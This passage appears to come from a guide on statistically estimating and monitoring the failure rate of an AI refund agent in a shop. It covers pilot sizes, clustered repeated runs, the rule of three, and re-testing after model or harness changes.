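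This design also saves runs, because each run counts towards both comparisons. The 400 runs provide 200 with each tool list and 200 with each kind of reply, which is enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% about four times in five. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, as in the worked estimate, would take about 1,600 runs with each tool list. Running the same requests in every condition reduces these numbers somewhat, but a small pilot can still detect only large effects.

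The shop should also read the failed runs. Wang and colleagues adapted their seven failure types from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system can go wrong. A single run can have several of these types. If the agent both picks the wrong tool and misreads the price, the run will still fail if the shop fixes only the tool list.

### Repeated runs and perfect results

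Running ten requests ten times each gives much weaker evidence about the overall failure rate than running 100 requests once each, because repeat runs of the same request mostly give the same result. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% chance of success, ten runs on each of ten tasks from the whole set would estimate the overall failure rate about as precisely as one run on each of 14 tasks. Repetition is less of a problem when comparing two conditions on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

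The range should account for this clustering. METR (2026) resamples its results in three stages. It randomly draws groups of related tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks, and repeats the calculation many times to see how much the answer varies. The shop could do the same, with "refunds for damaged goods" as one group and "refunds for late delivery" as another. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a statistical model in which related tasks share part of their difficulty and repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

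A task can still carry a real risk of failure after a pilot with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%.

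To show that a wrong refund happens less than once in 1,000 runs, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without one. The rule also assumes independent runs, so 30 perfect runs of a single request show only that the agent can handle that request.

### When an estimate expires

Auditors have to revise their assessment when they learn something new, and they may reuse information from an earlier audit only after checking that it is still relevant and reliable. Likewise, after a change to the model, the harness, the tool set or an external service, the shop needs to revise its estimate and check any earlier information before reusing it.

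Failure risk depends on the harness as well as the model. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, with the full tool list visible and no irrelevant tools, moving GPT-5.1 to the OpenClaw harness lowered its failure rate by almost as much as replacing it with GPT-5.4. A harness update could also raise the rate, and it may take effect without anyone on the team choosing to install it.

The shop should record the model version, harness version, list of tools and services used with each estimate. If the model or harness changes, the shop should repeat the whole pilot, since either can affect every task. If only the payment provider's interface changes, it can repeat just the tasks that involve payments. A few new tools from an unrelated server probably matter little to a strong model, but the shop should test again if it adds a second tool that issues refunds.

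Some changes come without notice, so the shop could also run 30 test tasks every week. If the true failure rate is 10% and the runs are independent, seven or more failures will occur by chance about once in 40 weeks, so seven is a reasonable alarm level. But if the rate doubled to 20%, the alarm would go off in only about 39% of weeks. Comparing every real refund with the payment provider's records would cover far more cases and catch wrong amounts sooner, but it would miss requests the agent never understood.
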